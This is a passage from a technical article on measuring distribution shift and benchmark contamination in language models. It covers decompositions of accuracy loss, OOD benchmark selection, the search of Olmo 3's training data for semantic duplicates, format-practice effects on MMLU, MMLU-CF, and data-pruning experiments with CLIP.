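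*Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (2023) covered seven tasks. Among fine-tuned models, the correlation between Jensen-Shannon divergence and the fall in performance was 0.43 for sentiment analysis but −0.02 for question answering, the task most like MMLU. Among models given only a few examples in the prompt, it was between −0.04 and 0.20 on every task. A distance in vocabulary can therefore describe a test, but it doesn't reliably predict lost accuracy, which has to be measured separately.

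### Splitting a fall in accuracy

A model can lose accuracy through covariate shift, concept shift or both. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) presents a way to estimate the loss from each separately. The method compares the model's errors on inputs common to the training and test data, where a change in the inputs cannot explain a difference in error.

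Let P be the reference distribution and Q the distribution of one part of the test. R_P(x) is the model's expected error on input x when the answers follow the relation in P, and R_Q(x) is the same under Q. S is a distribution over the shared inputs. The rise in error is then

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]
&=\bigl(\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]\bigr)\\
&\quad+\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q-R_P]\\
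&\quad+\bigl(\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]\bigr).
\end{aligned}$$

The top line is large if the test contains more of the question types that the model already found hard in the reference data. The middle line holds the inputs fixed and changes only how they relate to the answer, so it measures concept shift. The bottom line covers questions that are rare or absent in the reference data.

In an invented example, a model is wrong on 20% of held-out reference questions and 45% of health questions. On inputs shared by both sets, its error is 28% with the reference answers and 30% with the test's answers. Of the 25-point rise, 8 points come from familiar but harder questions, 2 from a changed relation between questions and answers, and 15 from unfamiliar questions. The obvious remedy would be more training questions on the unfamiliar topics.

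Nobody has a sample from S, so Cai and colleagues construct one by reweighting. They choose a density that is high only where both p and q, the densities of the two collections, are high:

$$s(x)\propto\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}.$$

The weights come from a classifier like the one used to compute the proxy A-distance. Let π(x) be its estimate of the probability that x came from the test. With equal numbers of reference and test items, a reference item gets the weight π(x) and a test item gets 1 − π(x). An item that the classifier confidently assigns to its true source gets a weight near zero, and an ambiguous item gets a much larger one. If a share α of the items comes from the test, dividing both weights by (1 − α)π(x) + α(1 − π(x)) corrects for the imbalance. The weighted error rates then estimate the two averages over S.

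Cai and colleagues tested this on cases where they knew why accuracy fell. In one, they trained a model to predict employment in West Virginia from census data, but deliberately left out education, which affects employment and differs between West Virginia and Maryland. The model was 70% accurate in West Virginia and 61% accurate in Maryland. The method attributed a substantial part of the drop to a change in the relation between the model's inputs and employment. A new model that included education was 70% accurate in Maryland.

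They also trained a model only on people aged 25 or younger and applied it to the general population. This time most of the loss fell in the term for unfamiliar inputs, and training on people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When the training data merely overrepresented young people, the term for familiar but harder inputs grew, and reweighting that data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

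Two collections of exam questions rarely contain the same question word for word, so the evaluator has to compare embeddings instead. The middle term then includes any difference that the embedding leaves out. A large value could mean that the right answers changed, or that the test questions are trickier versions of similar-looking reference questions. The same problem arose in the education example, where the relation appeared to change because the model lacked a relevant fact about each person.

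A second experiment, on satellite images, confirms how much the representation matters. Cai and colleagues examined a method that trains a model to make its internal features similar for the old and new images. The method reduced the loss due to changed features but increased the loss due to a changed relation between features and labels, and accuracy on the new images was no better than with ordinary training.

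The split also requires the training data and the test subject to overlap. With a medical fine-tuning set and abstract algebra, the shared distribution would depend on a handful of odd questions. If w are the question weights, (Σw)²/Σw² is the number of equally weighted questions that would be about as informative. If this number is 5 or 10, the split means very little.

### Separating distance from difficulty

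*Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* separates distance from difficulty with a second model, trained on the target domain itself. Write A_RR for the accuracy of a model trained and tested on the reference domain, A_Rk for the same model tested on domain k, and A_kk for a model trained and tested on k. Then

$$A_{RR}-A_{Rk}=(A_{RR}-A_{kk})+(A_{kk}-A_{Rk}).$$

The first bracket on the right compares performance on the two domains when each model is trained on the domain it is tested on, so it reflects the difference in difficulty. The second is the performance lost by training on the wrong domain. The correlation between the total drop and the difficulty term was 0.86 in question answering and above 0.9 in four other tasks. Some correlation is inevitable because the difficulty term is part of the total drop. Even so, much of the apparent failure to generalise came from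 moving to a harder domain.

MMLU's smallest subjects have too few questions to train a model on, so measuring A_kk for them would require a larger question bank from outside MMLU. For professional medicine, the practice questions for the licensing exam can serve as that bank. For subjects without one, evaluators have to use expert scores or pilot models instead.

Şimşek, Hall and Sagun (2022), in *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples*, proposed a confusion score that can be computed without the correct answers. They trained a group of image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and for each test image averaged the probabilities that the classifiers gave to each class. The confusion score is the entropy of that average, which is zero if all the classifiers give the same class a probability of 1 and highest if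 the averaged probabilities are equal. They averaged the score over the course of training.

The mean confusion score was 0.36 on CIFAR-10's own test images and between 0.54 and 0.64 on three OOD collections with the same classes. Accuracy fell from 83% to between 57% and 71%, and most of the fall came from images with high confusion scores. An evaluator could compute the same score for MMLU from the probabilities that several fine-tuned copies of a model assign to options A to D. However, the score doesn't measure difficulty alone, since classifiers may disagree about an image because it is blurred and hard for anyone to classify, or because their training data contained nothing like it.

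### Choosing OOD data by similarity and by failure

The BOSS benchmark uses both similarity and performance to select its datasets. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) built it in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* because earlier studies often paired datasets that were nearly alike. A common pairing for sentiment analysis was two sets of film reviews, IMDb and SST, whose centroids had a similarity of 84.6 on a scale where identical sets score 100.

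For each task, Yuan and colleagues first chose a large and varied ID dataset. For sentiment, they used Amazon reviews from 29 product categories. They then measured the similarity between datasets, fine-tuned T5-large on the ID dataset and tested it on every candidate OOD dataset. They discarded candidates too similar to the ID data and kept at most one from each source of text, giving priority to the one on which the model's performance dropped most.

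| Dataset | Source | Similarity to Amazon | Accuracy after training on Amazon (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (ID) | Product reviews | 100 | 90.9 |
| DSC | Product reviews | 86.0 | 95.6 |
| DynaSent | Adversarial sentences | 57.3 | 47.4 |
| Yelp | Business reviews | 49.2 | 89.3 |
| IMDb | Film reviews | 36.7 | 92.7 |
| SST | Film reviews | 33.7 | 75.2 |
| SemEval | Tweets | 24.7 | 49.9 |

They selected DynaSent, SST and SemEval. In the table, accuracy follows similarity only loosely. IMDb is much farther from Amazon than DynaSent is, yet the model does better on IMDb than on Amazon itself, perhaps partly because IMDb has no neutral reviews. DynaSent and Yelp have almost identical centroids, with a similarity of 89.0, but the model's accuracy on them differs by 42 points. People wrote many of DynaSent's sentences to fool a model, which an average of embeddings does not capture.

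Choosing the datasets with the largest performance drops makes sense for a benchmark that should stay challenging. But low scores on BOSS cannot show that distance from the training data causes failure, because the datasets were chosen partly for those drops.

*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, applies the selection to single items. It started from pictures in which people had labelled the objects. Two older models, CLIP and BLIP-2, scored how well each picture matched the name of an object in it. A model flagged an item as a candidate if the score was below a threshold or another object's name fitted better. Items flagged by one of the two models form a "simple" OOD set, items flagged by both form a "hard" one, and people checked samples. Typical cases are small objects at the edge of a scene or familiar objects in unusual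 forms. On yes-or-no questions, where guessing gives 50%, OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o answered 92.0% correctly for ordinary items, 73.4% for the simple set and 65.1% for the hard set.

To show that these items are OOD and not merely difficult, Lin, Bai and colleagues examined 50 open models whose published training sources included COCO, a large collection of captioned photographs. They applied the same selection to COCO's training images and checked whether any caption or other annotation in a model's training data mentioned the flagged object. For 49 of the 50 models, they could be confident that the object was mentioned in at most 5% of cases.

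This is better evidence than most benchmarks offer, but it supports only a narrow conclusion. The models had trained on pictures from the collection being examined, just without a mention of the object. The 50 models also include many sizes of the same few families, trained on similar data. The calculation that at least 89% of comparable models would show the same result treats them as independent, which overstates the certainty.

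The caption check does not rule out difficulty either. A small object at the edge of a scene is hard to see, which may be why it goes unmentioned as well as why a model misses it.

### Inferring a shift from low accuracy

The training data of GPT-4o and Gemini are secret, so Lin, Bai and colleagues used performance alone to judge whether items were OOD for these models. Both models did significantly worse on the OOD items, and their performance dropped by a similar amount to that of two open models. The researchers concluded that the items were OOD for GPT-4o and Gemini too. But blurred pictures might cause similar drops in all four models without being OOD for any of them.

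Zhou and colleagues had made the inference more directly in 2024. They defined shift as the gap between a model's pre-training data and the test, and used accuracy as a proxy because the pre-training data were usually unpublished. They gave four models images from eleven public datasets without worked examples, and concluded that the shift was large where accuracy was close to guessing. Four medical datasets met this condition and became the basis of the study. On 77 tissue images from one hospital, for instance, Gemini correctly judged whether a tumour was present about 55% of the time.

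A score near chance does not show that a test lies far from the training data. Unfamiliar data may well lead to such a score, but so may difficult images, unreliable labels or a confusing prompt. Sorting skin lesions into seven diagnoses, for example, is hard for most people, however many photographs of skin they have seen. And if low accuracy defines a shift, models do badly under shift by definition, and no experiment could contradict that finding. Using accuracy as a proxy would also have made college chemistry a large shift for GPT-3, which scored 26% on it in 2020, although its pre-training text very probably included plenty of chemistry.

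Zhou and colleagues wanted to find datasets on which the models needed help, and low accuracy was a reasonable way to identify them. To support a claim about distribution shift, however, an evaluator needs to measure distance from the training data independently of the score and keep difficulty as constant as possible. For a model fine-tuned on elementary science, the evaluator could use separate pilot models to pick biology and law questions of equal difficulty, measure how far each set lies from the fine-tuning data, and only then compare how much accuracy on each set changes after fine-tuning.

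## Searching the pre-training data for the test's content

An average distance works reasonably well when the reference data are a fine-tuning set, but it can mislead when they are a pre-training corpus. A corpus of several trillion words may look nothing like abstract algebra on average and still contain all 100 of MMLU's abstract algebra questions with their answers. To call a subject OOD relative to the corpus, an evaluator has to search the corpus for each question and record how closely the nearest material matches it.

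### Four grades of exposure

The closest match is an exact copy, a training text that contains the question word for word, apart from formatting. A reworded copy, or semantic duplicate, has the same content in different words. A reworded copy of MMLU's question about the man who fires a gun through his neighbour's window might describe the same case with other names and a barking dog instead of a party. Practice on the same type of task, such as four-option questions about other crimes, is a weaker form of exposure. The weakest form is text on the same topic, such as a criminal law textbook that contains no questions.

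A model that has seen an exact copy of a question can recall the letter of the answer without knowing any law, while one that has seen a reworded copy must at least match the two versions. Practice on the task type helps with every question in that format, whatever the subject. Text on the topic supplies the knowledge MMLU is meant to measure, so seeing it in pre-training is not a flaw in the score, but it does undermine the claim that the subject is OOD relative to the pre-training corpus.

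Developers can increase the weaker kinds of exposure without copying any questions. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a classifier that scores pre-training documents by how closely they resemble benchmark questions. By default, the method keeps only the top-scoring 10% of the text, so the topics and task types of those benchmarks become more common in training.

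A single label, "contaminated" or "clean", cannot describe a test whose subjects differ in grade. If the corpus contained an exact copy of every professional medicine question and no other MMLU questions, the overlap would be under 2% of MMLU, and many people would call the test clean despite the fully copied subject. Calling it contaminated would discard 56 unaffected subjects. The label also depends on which grade counts as contamination, which papers often don't specify.

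A more informative description gives the share of each subject at each grade. Let s_kg be the share of subject k's questions whose closest match in the corpus is of grade g, and A_kg the model's accuracy on those questions. The subject's accuracy is then

$$A_k=\sum_g s_{kg}A_{kg},\qquad \sum_g s_{kg}=1.$$

Suppose a model scores 80% in both professional medicine and nutrition. In medicine, half of the questions have reworded copies in the corpus, and the model gets 95% of those right and 65% of the others. In nutrition, no question has a copy. The two scores are equal, but the medicine score may owe a good deal to the copies. (It may also owe nothing to them, if the copied questions happen to be the easy ones.)

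### The search of Olmo 3's training data

Few developers publish their training data, so outsiders can rarely measure these shares. The Allen Institute for AI is an exception, having published the data for its open model Olmo 3. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched a 1% random sample of the model's pre-training data and all of its post-training data, about 260 gigabytes of text. Post-training here means the fine-tuning stages that turn the pre-trained model into an assistant.

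They searched the pre-training data for four reasoning tests. MBPP consists of short Python exercises for beginners, and CodeForces consists of programming contest problems. MuSR's murder mysteries are long stories in which the reader must work out which of two suspects is guilty. ZebraLogic contains logic-grid puzzles, which give clues about who lives in which house and owns which pet.

The search had two stages. An embedding model first ranked the training texts by cosine similarity to each test item. For MBPP and CodeForces, Gemini 3 Flash then judged up to 100 candidates per item from each training dataset, all from the most similar 0.1% of texts. Gemini 3 Pro, a stronger model, rechecked the pairs that Gemini 3 Flash had accepted. The second stage is necessary because high similarity doesn't guarantee a duplicate. Only 60–85% of pairs with a cosine above 0.8 were duplicates, and almost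 none below about 0.35 were.

Spiesberger and colleagues define a semantic duplicate as a training item that teaches a model enough to solve the test item. In one MBPP exercise, the task is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. In its match from the corpus, the task is to find the largest sum of any stretch of a list of numbers. The texts have little in common, but if each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, the same algorithm solves both. Pairs like this, with different problem statements but the same algorithm, made up 63% of the CodeForces duplicates and 43% of the MBPP duplicates. Ordinary paraphrases in the same language made up only 10% and 19%.

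The four tests turned out to have very different levels of exposure:

- Every MBPP item had at least one semantic duplicate.
- For CodeForces, 75.9% of problems had one.
- At least 49.5% of ZebraLogic's puzzles had exact copies in the data for the last stage of post-training, although Olmo's developers had filtered their data and used ZebraLogic to report the model's ability. They have since corrected the error.
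- MuSR had no duplicates that the search could find.

Standard filters would have removed few of the semantic duplicates. Most filters look for shared strings, such as 13 consecutive words or 50 consecutive characters. Spiesberger and colleagues reproduced the published procedures for several models and applied them to the pairs they had found. The best single filter, the 50-character match used for GPT-4, removed 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.3% of the MBPP pairs. All the filters together removed 10.9% and 0.6%. So when a developer says it has decontaminated its data, it is usually talking about exact copies, and the ZebraLogic case shows that the claim can be wrong even about those.

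### How far to trust the counts

People labelled a sample of pairs to check the first judge. It accepted at least 96% of the pairs they labelled exact or equivalent. When the test item was only a special case of the training item, the judge missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs and 16.5% of the MBPP pairs. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of non-duplicates in any category. Because the judge missed more than it wrongly accepted, Spiesberger and colleagues call their figures lower bounds.

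That reasoning is less secure for the share of items with at least one duplicate, because one mistake among 100 candidates is enough to count an item. If the judges wrongly accepted a random 1% of candidates, the share of items that appeared to have a duplicate when none did would be

$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 0.63.$$

This hardly matters for MBPP, where the closest match was a duplicate for about 90% of items. For CodeForces, the closest match was a duplicate for only 28.4% of problems, and the rest of the 75.9% came from matches further down the list. The 75.9% is therefore less certain than the MBPP result, although the second judge should have removed many false matches, and the first judge accepted no unrelated pair in the hand-labelled CodeForces sample.

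Finding no copies of a question in a sample of the corpus is also weak evidence that the full corpus contains none. If the full corpus contains m copies, a 1% random sample misses all of them with probability 0.99^m. The sample would miss a question with 100 copies 37% of the time, and a question would need about 300 copies to have a 95% chance of being found.

The functional definition would be difficult to apply to MMLU. A programming exercise and its solution teach a method, but many MMLU questions test a single fact, so any sentence that states the fact is enough to answer them. Nearly every question that a model could answer from knowledge would then have a "duplicate", and the term would no longer distinguish leaked test questions from ordinary text about the subject. For a knowledge test, the judge should accept only training texts that pose the question as duplicates, and should count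 texts that state the fact separately, as exposure by topic.

### What training on duplicates does to the score

Finding a duplicate does not establish that it raised the score. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore split each of three tests in half and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, with worked solutions written by Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model. They then tested the model on the original items from both halves and on a control test from a related field. They also fine-tuned it on the non-duplicate corpus texts most similar to the test items.

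The table gives accuracy in per cent. The "seen" half is the half whose duplicates were in the fine-tuning data. A range covers results for several kinds of semantic duplicate or several sources of similar text.

| Test and control | Fine-tuning data | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, True Detective | None | 66.0 | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
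| | Semantic duplicates | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 | 28.3–29.8 |
| | Similar texts | – | 65.3–68.6 | 25.1–26.7 |
| ZebraLogic, ARC-Challenge | None | 36.9 | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| | Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 28.0–39.2 | 28.4–36.8 | 49.3–50.7 |
| | Similar texts | – | 22.9 | – |
| MBPP, HumanEval | None | 46.4 | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
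| | Similar texts | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

On MuSR, scores on both halves rose by about 20 points, whether the duplicates were exact or not, and the control stayed flat. Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern shallow generalisation, meaning that the gain extends to new items of the same test but not to related tests. On ZebraLogic, only exact copies helped, and the most heavily altered puzzles lowered accuracy by more than eight points. The ZebraLogic results are hard to interpret because the model had already trained on about half of the puzzles.

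MBPP does not fit the pattern. Exact copies mostly raised scores on the copied items, while semantic duplicates raised scores on both halves of MBPP and on HumanEval, a different programming test, where the gain was nearly 12 points. This looks like a real improvement in programming ability. The 7-point gain on MBPP's unseen half is uncertain, since each score has a standard error of about 3.4 points.

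The fine-tuning data contain no copy of an unseen item in any wording, only other items from the same test, so the gain on the unseen half comes from practice on the task type. On MuSR, the seen half gained no more than the unseen half, so training on a duplicate of the tested item added no measurable benefit. Part of the gain may also come from the worked solutions. Accuracy reached about 86% when Opus 4.5 wrote them and about 82% when a weaker model, GPT-4.1 mini, did.

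The similar texts are meant to rule out topic as the explanation, and they produced no clear gain on any test. This comparison is weak for MuSR, because the most similar texts had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4 and none was a puzzle like MuSR's. Newly generated murder mysteries that duplicate no test item would be a better control. If those also raised the score by 20 points, duplication would not be the cause.

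### Duplicates at a realistic rate

Half a test's worth of duplicates is a much larger dose than most fine-tuning data would contain, so Spiesberger and colleagues also estimated a natural rate. For MBPP, 40% of the texts in the most similar 0.1% were duplicates, which is about 4 in every 10,000 training examples for each test item. They fine-tuned three models on 10,000 examples, either without duplicates or with 500 of the examples replaced by four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR items. This is the accuracy after ten passes through the data:

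| Model | Half | No duplicates | Semantic duplicates | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Seen | 52.5 | 69.4 | 75.5 |
| | Unseen | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | Seen | 60.4 | 73.6 | 99.2 |
| | Unseen | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Seen | 62.3 | 77.6 | 100.0 |
| | Unseen | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

Semantic duplicates raised accuracy on the unseen half by 10 to 11 points in all three models. With exact copies, the Qwen models answered almost every copied item correctly, which looks like memorisation, but with semantic duplicates they stayed below 80% on the same items.

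The rate is natural only in a limited sense, because it comes from beginners' programming exercises, which are common on the internet, while the search found no MuSR duplicates. Because all 125 items had duplicates at once, one training example in twenty was a murder mystery. Olmo showed no effect on the unseen half after five passes, and part of the later gap arose because the model without duplicates got worse.

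Spiesberger and colleagues also warn that their control tests are weak. Olmo 3 scores 28% on True Detective, where guessing gives about 24%, so the test is probably too hard to show a modest gain in reasoning. ARC-Challenge consists of science questions, and one would not expect practice on logic puzzles to help much with those. An unchanged score on either test is therefore only weak evidence that the gains did not transfer. They recommend choosing a control test that is from the same field and on which the model scores well above chance.

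They also consider the objection that a model may be useful, however shallow its generalisation, if developers can bring every common task into the training data. That is a reasonable goal for a product, but the model's scores would then measure performance on familiar tasks, and anyone reporting them would have to drop the claim about OOD data.

### Practice on the test's format

Exposure to the task type can change MMLU scores even when no question has leaked. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared 56 pre-trained models that developers had trained before or after November 2023. From about that time, developers' reports began to mention practices such as adding question-and-answer data to pre-training. To compare models of different sizes, they fitted

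$$A=\alpha\max(0,\log C-c_e)+\theta N+r+\varepsilon.$$

A is a model's accuracy, C is the computation used for pre-training, c_e is the point at which scores start to rise above guessing, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models at equal computation. ε is random error.

That advantage was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material before testing it, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU. The advantage fell to 0.5 points on both tests. Fine-tuning only the older models created a similar gap of 8.6 points on MMLU. Giving both groups the same further practice removed that gap too.

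Equal scores after equal fine-tuning don't rule out that the newer models started with more relevant knowledge, because the fine-tuning might have supplied what the older ones lacked. A second experiment therefore changed the test instead of the models. ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, usually show the model only the question and compare the probabilities it assigns to each possible answer. In this "cloze" format, newer models had no significant advantage. When the researchers listed the options with letters, as MMLU does, newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. On MMLU, switching from letters to cloze reduced the lead from 6.8 points to 0.8.

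Memorised questions would probably have helped in both formats, so the lead on MMLU came mainly from skill at choosing among lettered options. This finding concerns models from 2024 and earlier, and practice with lettered options has probably become standard since. The finding still matters for small models and fine-tuning experiments. All 57 MMLU subjects use the same format, so a model with little practice in it could improve in every subject after fine-tuning on any four-option questions.

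A follow-up paper, *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026), points out a weakness in the adjustment. The practice questions supplied with MMLU mostly test reading comprehension, while MMLU itself tests knowledge. The paper also reports that one model's accuracy on a mathematics test varied by over 16 points depending on which of four datasets it had practised on.

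Wang and Heckel instead train each model on the test's own questions, giving it the answer to only one, from which it learns the format. The model then answers each of the other questions several times, and training rewards the answers that match the most common one. Before this step, models specially trained in mathematical reasoning scored an average of 27 points higher than Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model most of them derive from. Afterwards the gap almost vanished, although DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's solutions, kept an advantage.

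The practice may teach more than format, since rewarding the majority answer could improve the model's reasoning. In that case, the original 27-point lead was a real difference that the practice removed. Wang and Heckel checked that the gains extend to test questions left out of the practice, but those questions have the same style and difficulty. For MMLU, comparing lettered and cloze versions takes less work and is easier to interpret.

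### When the corpus is closed

For most leading models, only the developer can search the pre-training data as was done for Olmo 3. Detecting exposure from a model's behaviour works poorly. *Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need* (2024) trained LLaMA2-7B on 500 MMLU questions, then applied a detection method to those and 500 others. After one pass of training, the method was right about 51% of the time, barely better than chance. After ten passes, it was right about 80% of the time. A question that appears only once or twice in the pre-training data would therefore be almost undetectable this way.

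An evaluator can write new questions after the training cutoff, the date of the latest text in the training data. LiveBench, for instance, draws on recent mathematics competitions, research papers and news. This rules out exact copies if the developer states the cutoff correctly and includes later rounds of fine-tuning, but the training data may still contain reworded versions. Most of the CodeForces duplicates had a different problem statement but the same algorithm, and a new contest problem could have a similar duplicate in older training data. Among MMLU's subjects, a new question on recent foreign policy is likely to have new content, while a new question in abstract algebra is likely to resemble an old exercise.

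Another option is to rewrite the test. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) did this with classic psychology experiments given to language models. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model seemed to reproduce the human tendency to conform, with an effect of 46%, but replacing the surface content reduced the effect to 4%. A plausible explanation is that the model had recognized a famous experiment. But the effect of how a choice is worded grew after the same kind of change, so new content can also alter results in ways other than preventing recall.

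The best-known attempt at a contamination-free MMLU is MMLU-CF, from Microsoft Research. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2024) extracted 2.7 million multiple-choice questions from public websites rather than rewriting MMLU's own. They filtered these for quality and difficulty and kept 20,000 in 14 disciplines. They rephrased each question, shuffled its options, and in about half of the questions replaced one option with "None of the other choices". Half of the questions are public, and the other 10,000 form a secret test set.

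GPT-4o scored 88.0% on MMLU and 73.4% on MMLU-CF. This 14.6-point drop is not a measure of contamination, as the effects of the separate changes make clear:

| Version of the MMLU-CF test | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 79.8 | 65.3 | 63.8 |
| Questions rephrased | 78.6 | 63.1 | 62.3 |
| Options also shuffled | 77.9 | 62.8 | 61.8 |
| One option also replaced | 73.4 | 58.2 | 57.1 |

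GPT-4o already scored 8.2 points lower on the new questions in their original wording. Zhao and colleagues deliberately chose harder questions, so difficulty probably explains much of that drop. Replacing an option lowered the score by another 4.5 points, but it also makes a question harder for someone who has never seen it. Only rephrasing and shuffling leave the difficulty roughly unchanged, and together they lowered the score by 1.9 points.

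The rewritten questions can be semantic duplicates of training data, because their originals come from public websites, a normal source of pre-training text. Keeping the test set secret prevents models from training on the rewritten version, but not on the originals. Zhao and colleagues ran a more direct test by applying the same changes to MMLU, and report that GPT-4o's accuracy fell more on MMLU than on MMLU-CF. They also found that some models, given only an MMLU question, produced its exact four options, which is strong evidence that the training data contained an exact copy.

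Scores by discipline vary widely. GPT-4o scored above 80% in biology, philosophy, law, health and psychology, but 60.2% in engineering, 56.1% in mathematics and 55.5% in computer science. Qwen2.5-72B was 11.4 points better than GPT-4o in mathematics and 7.6 points worse in philosophy, although their overall scores differ by only 1.8 points. Zhao and colleagues do not give MMLU scores for the same disciplines, so these figures cannot show where the 14.6 points were lost. The mix of subjects differs too, with computer science, one of the weakest disciplines, making up 13.1% of MMLU-CF's test set. (The computer science score for Qwen2.5-32B, 68.79, is identical to its history score and far above those of the other models, so it is probably a misprint.)

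Models scored almost the same on both halves of MMLU-CF before the public half was released, so a later model that does much better on the public half has probably trained on it. With 10,000 questions in each half and accuracy near 73%, a gap has to exceed about 1.2 points to be distinguishable from sampling error.

Developers can also search their own data and publish the result. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 test items, looking for shared passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. This is more thorough than the word-sequence filters that most model reports describe. But the search covered only the added training tasks, not the base model's pre-training corpus. When a corpus is closed, readers also have to trust that the developer's search worked. Outsiders were able to find the ZebraLogic copies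 because that data was open.

### Recording exposure by subject

An evaluator can record all this in a form with one column per subject. The entries below are invented, for a model whose corpus is open:

| | Professional medicine | Abstract algebra | Professional law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions searched | 272 | 100 | 1,534 |
| Exact copies | 19 | 0 found | 41 |
| Reworded copies | 61 | 4 | Not judged |
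| Same task type | Many four-option clinical cases | Few four-option questions, many proofs | Many four-option cases |
| Same topic | Textbooks and journals | Textbooks and lecture notes | Statutes and court opinions |
| Data searched | 1% of pre-training, all fine-tuning | 1% of pre-training, all fine-tuning | 1% of pre-training, all fine-tuning |
| Error rates of the judge | Missed 15%, wrongly accepted 2% | Missed 20%, wrongly accepted 1% | Too unreliable on long questions |

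Each question should count once, under its closest match, so that no question is counted as both an exact and a reworded copy. The form should never record "not judged" or "unknown" as "0 found", because the three mean different things. If the corpus is closed, most entries will be "unknown", and the row for the data searched should name the substitute evidence, such as a developer's report or the date the questions were written.

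The evaluator should then report accuracy separately for questions with and without copies. A higher score on the copied questions does not show that the copies caused it, because people may repeat easy questions more often. In Olmo 3's data, the easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have duplicates. Separating the two explanations requires removing the copies from the training data and retraining the model.

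## Testing whether overlap with pre-training explains a high score

The K2-Horizon team searched the training data of its open language models for passages from common tests and deleted the documents that matched. Of the 197,149 matches, 84.6% came from MMLU and MMLU-Pro (*K2-Horizon*, 2026). That is a lot of overlap, but the count doesn't show whether it would have added ten points to an MMLU score or none.

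Researchers can test whether overlap explains a high score with a removal experiment, in which they train the same model with and without the overlapping material and compare the scores. These experiments are expensive, and some of the most informative examples come from image models.

### Removing the nearest images

CLIP is an image model that learns to match pictures with captions, so it can classify a picture by choosing the class name that fits best. It did unusually well on tests designed to be OOD relative to ImageNet, a set of about 1.3 million labelled training images, mostly photographs. One of these tests, ImageNet-Sketch, consists of drawings of the same kinds of object. But versions of CLIP learn from hundreds of millions of web images, which include many drawings.

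Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, investigated this with LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images. A model trained on it correctly classified 35% of the test drawings that had no close counterpart in the collection, and up to 69% of those with a duplicate. This is only a correlation, so the researchers removed the similar images:

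1. They cut the collection to about 200 million images by dropping duplicates within it, and added ImageNet's training images.
2. For each test drawing t, they found the most similar ImageNet training image r and recorded the cosine similarity of the two embeddings,

$$s(t)=\max_{r\in\text{ImageNet}}\cos\bigl(E(t),E(r)\bigr).$$

3. They deleted every web image x that was more similar to t than that, so that cos(E(t), E(x)) > s(t).
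4. They trained CLIP from scratch on what remained and compared it with a CLIP trained on the unpruned data.

After the pruning, each test drawing was as far from the nearest training image as it is from the nearest ImageNet training image. The researchers repeated the procedure for five other tests, including ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

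| Training data | Images removed | ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | – | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 |
| Pruned for ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 |
| Pruned for ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7 | 46.9 | 69.5 |
| Pruned for all six tests | 12.4 million | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 |

Pruning the training images that were highly similar to ImageNet-Sketch removed about 4% of the data and lowered CLIP's score on that test by 5.4 points, to 44.8%. Based on models trained only on ImageNet, the researchers would have expected about 14%. They concluded that highly similar images helped but could not explain most of CLIP's performance, which they attributed to the scale and diversity of its training data.

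In the table, pruning for ImageNet-Sketch lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R as much as pruning for ImageNet-R itself did, perhaps because the two tests overlap in style. This points to a different explanation. The pruning also left most drawings in the training data. As Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledged, removing the images closest to a sketch of a dog still leaves sketches of other animals.

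### Removing a whole style

A year later, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, a largely overlapping group, tested that explanation in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024). They distinguished sample contamination (copies of test items) from domain contamination (items with the same style but different content). They labelled 19,000 web images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and trained classifiers on most of these labels. With a strict threshold, about 98% of the images that a classifier accepted as natural were natural.

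The classifiers first showed that the 2023 pruning had missed most of the renditions. Renditions made up at least 7.9% of the deduplicated web images and at least 6.4% of the images left after pruning for all six tests.

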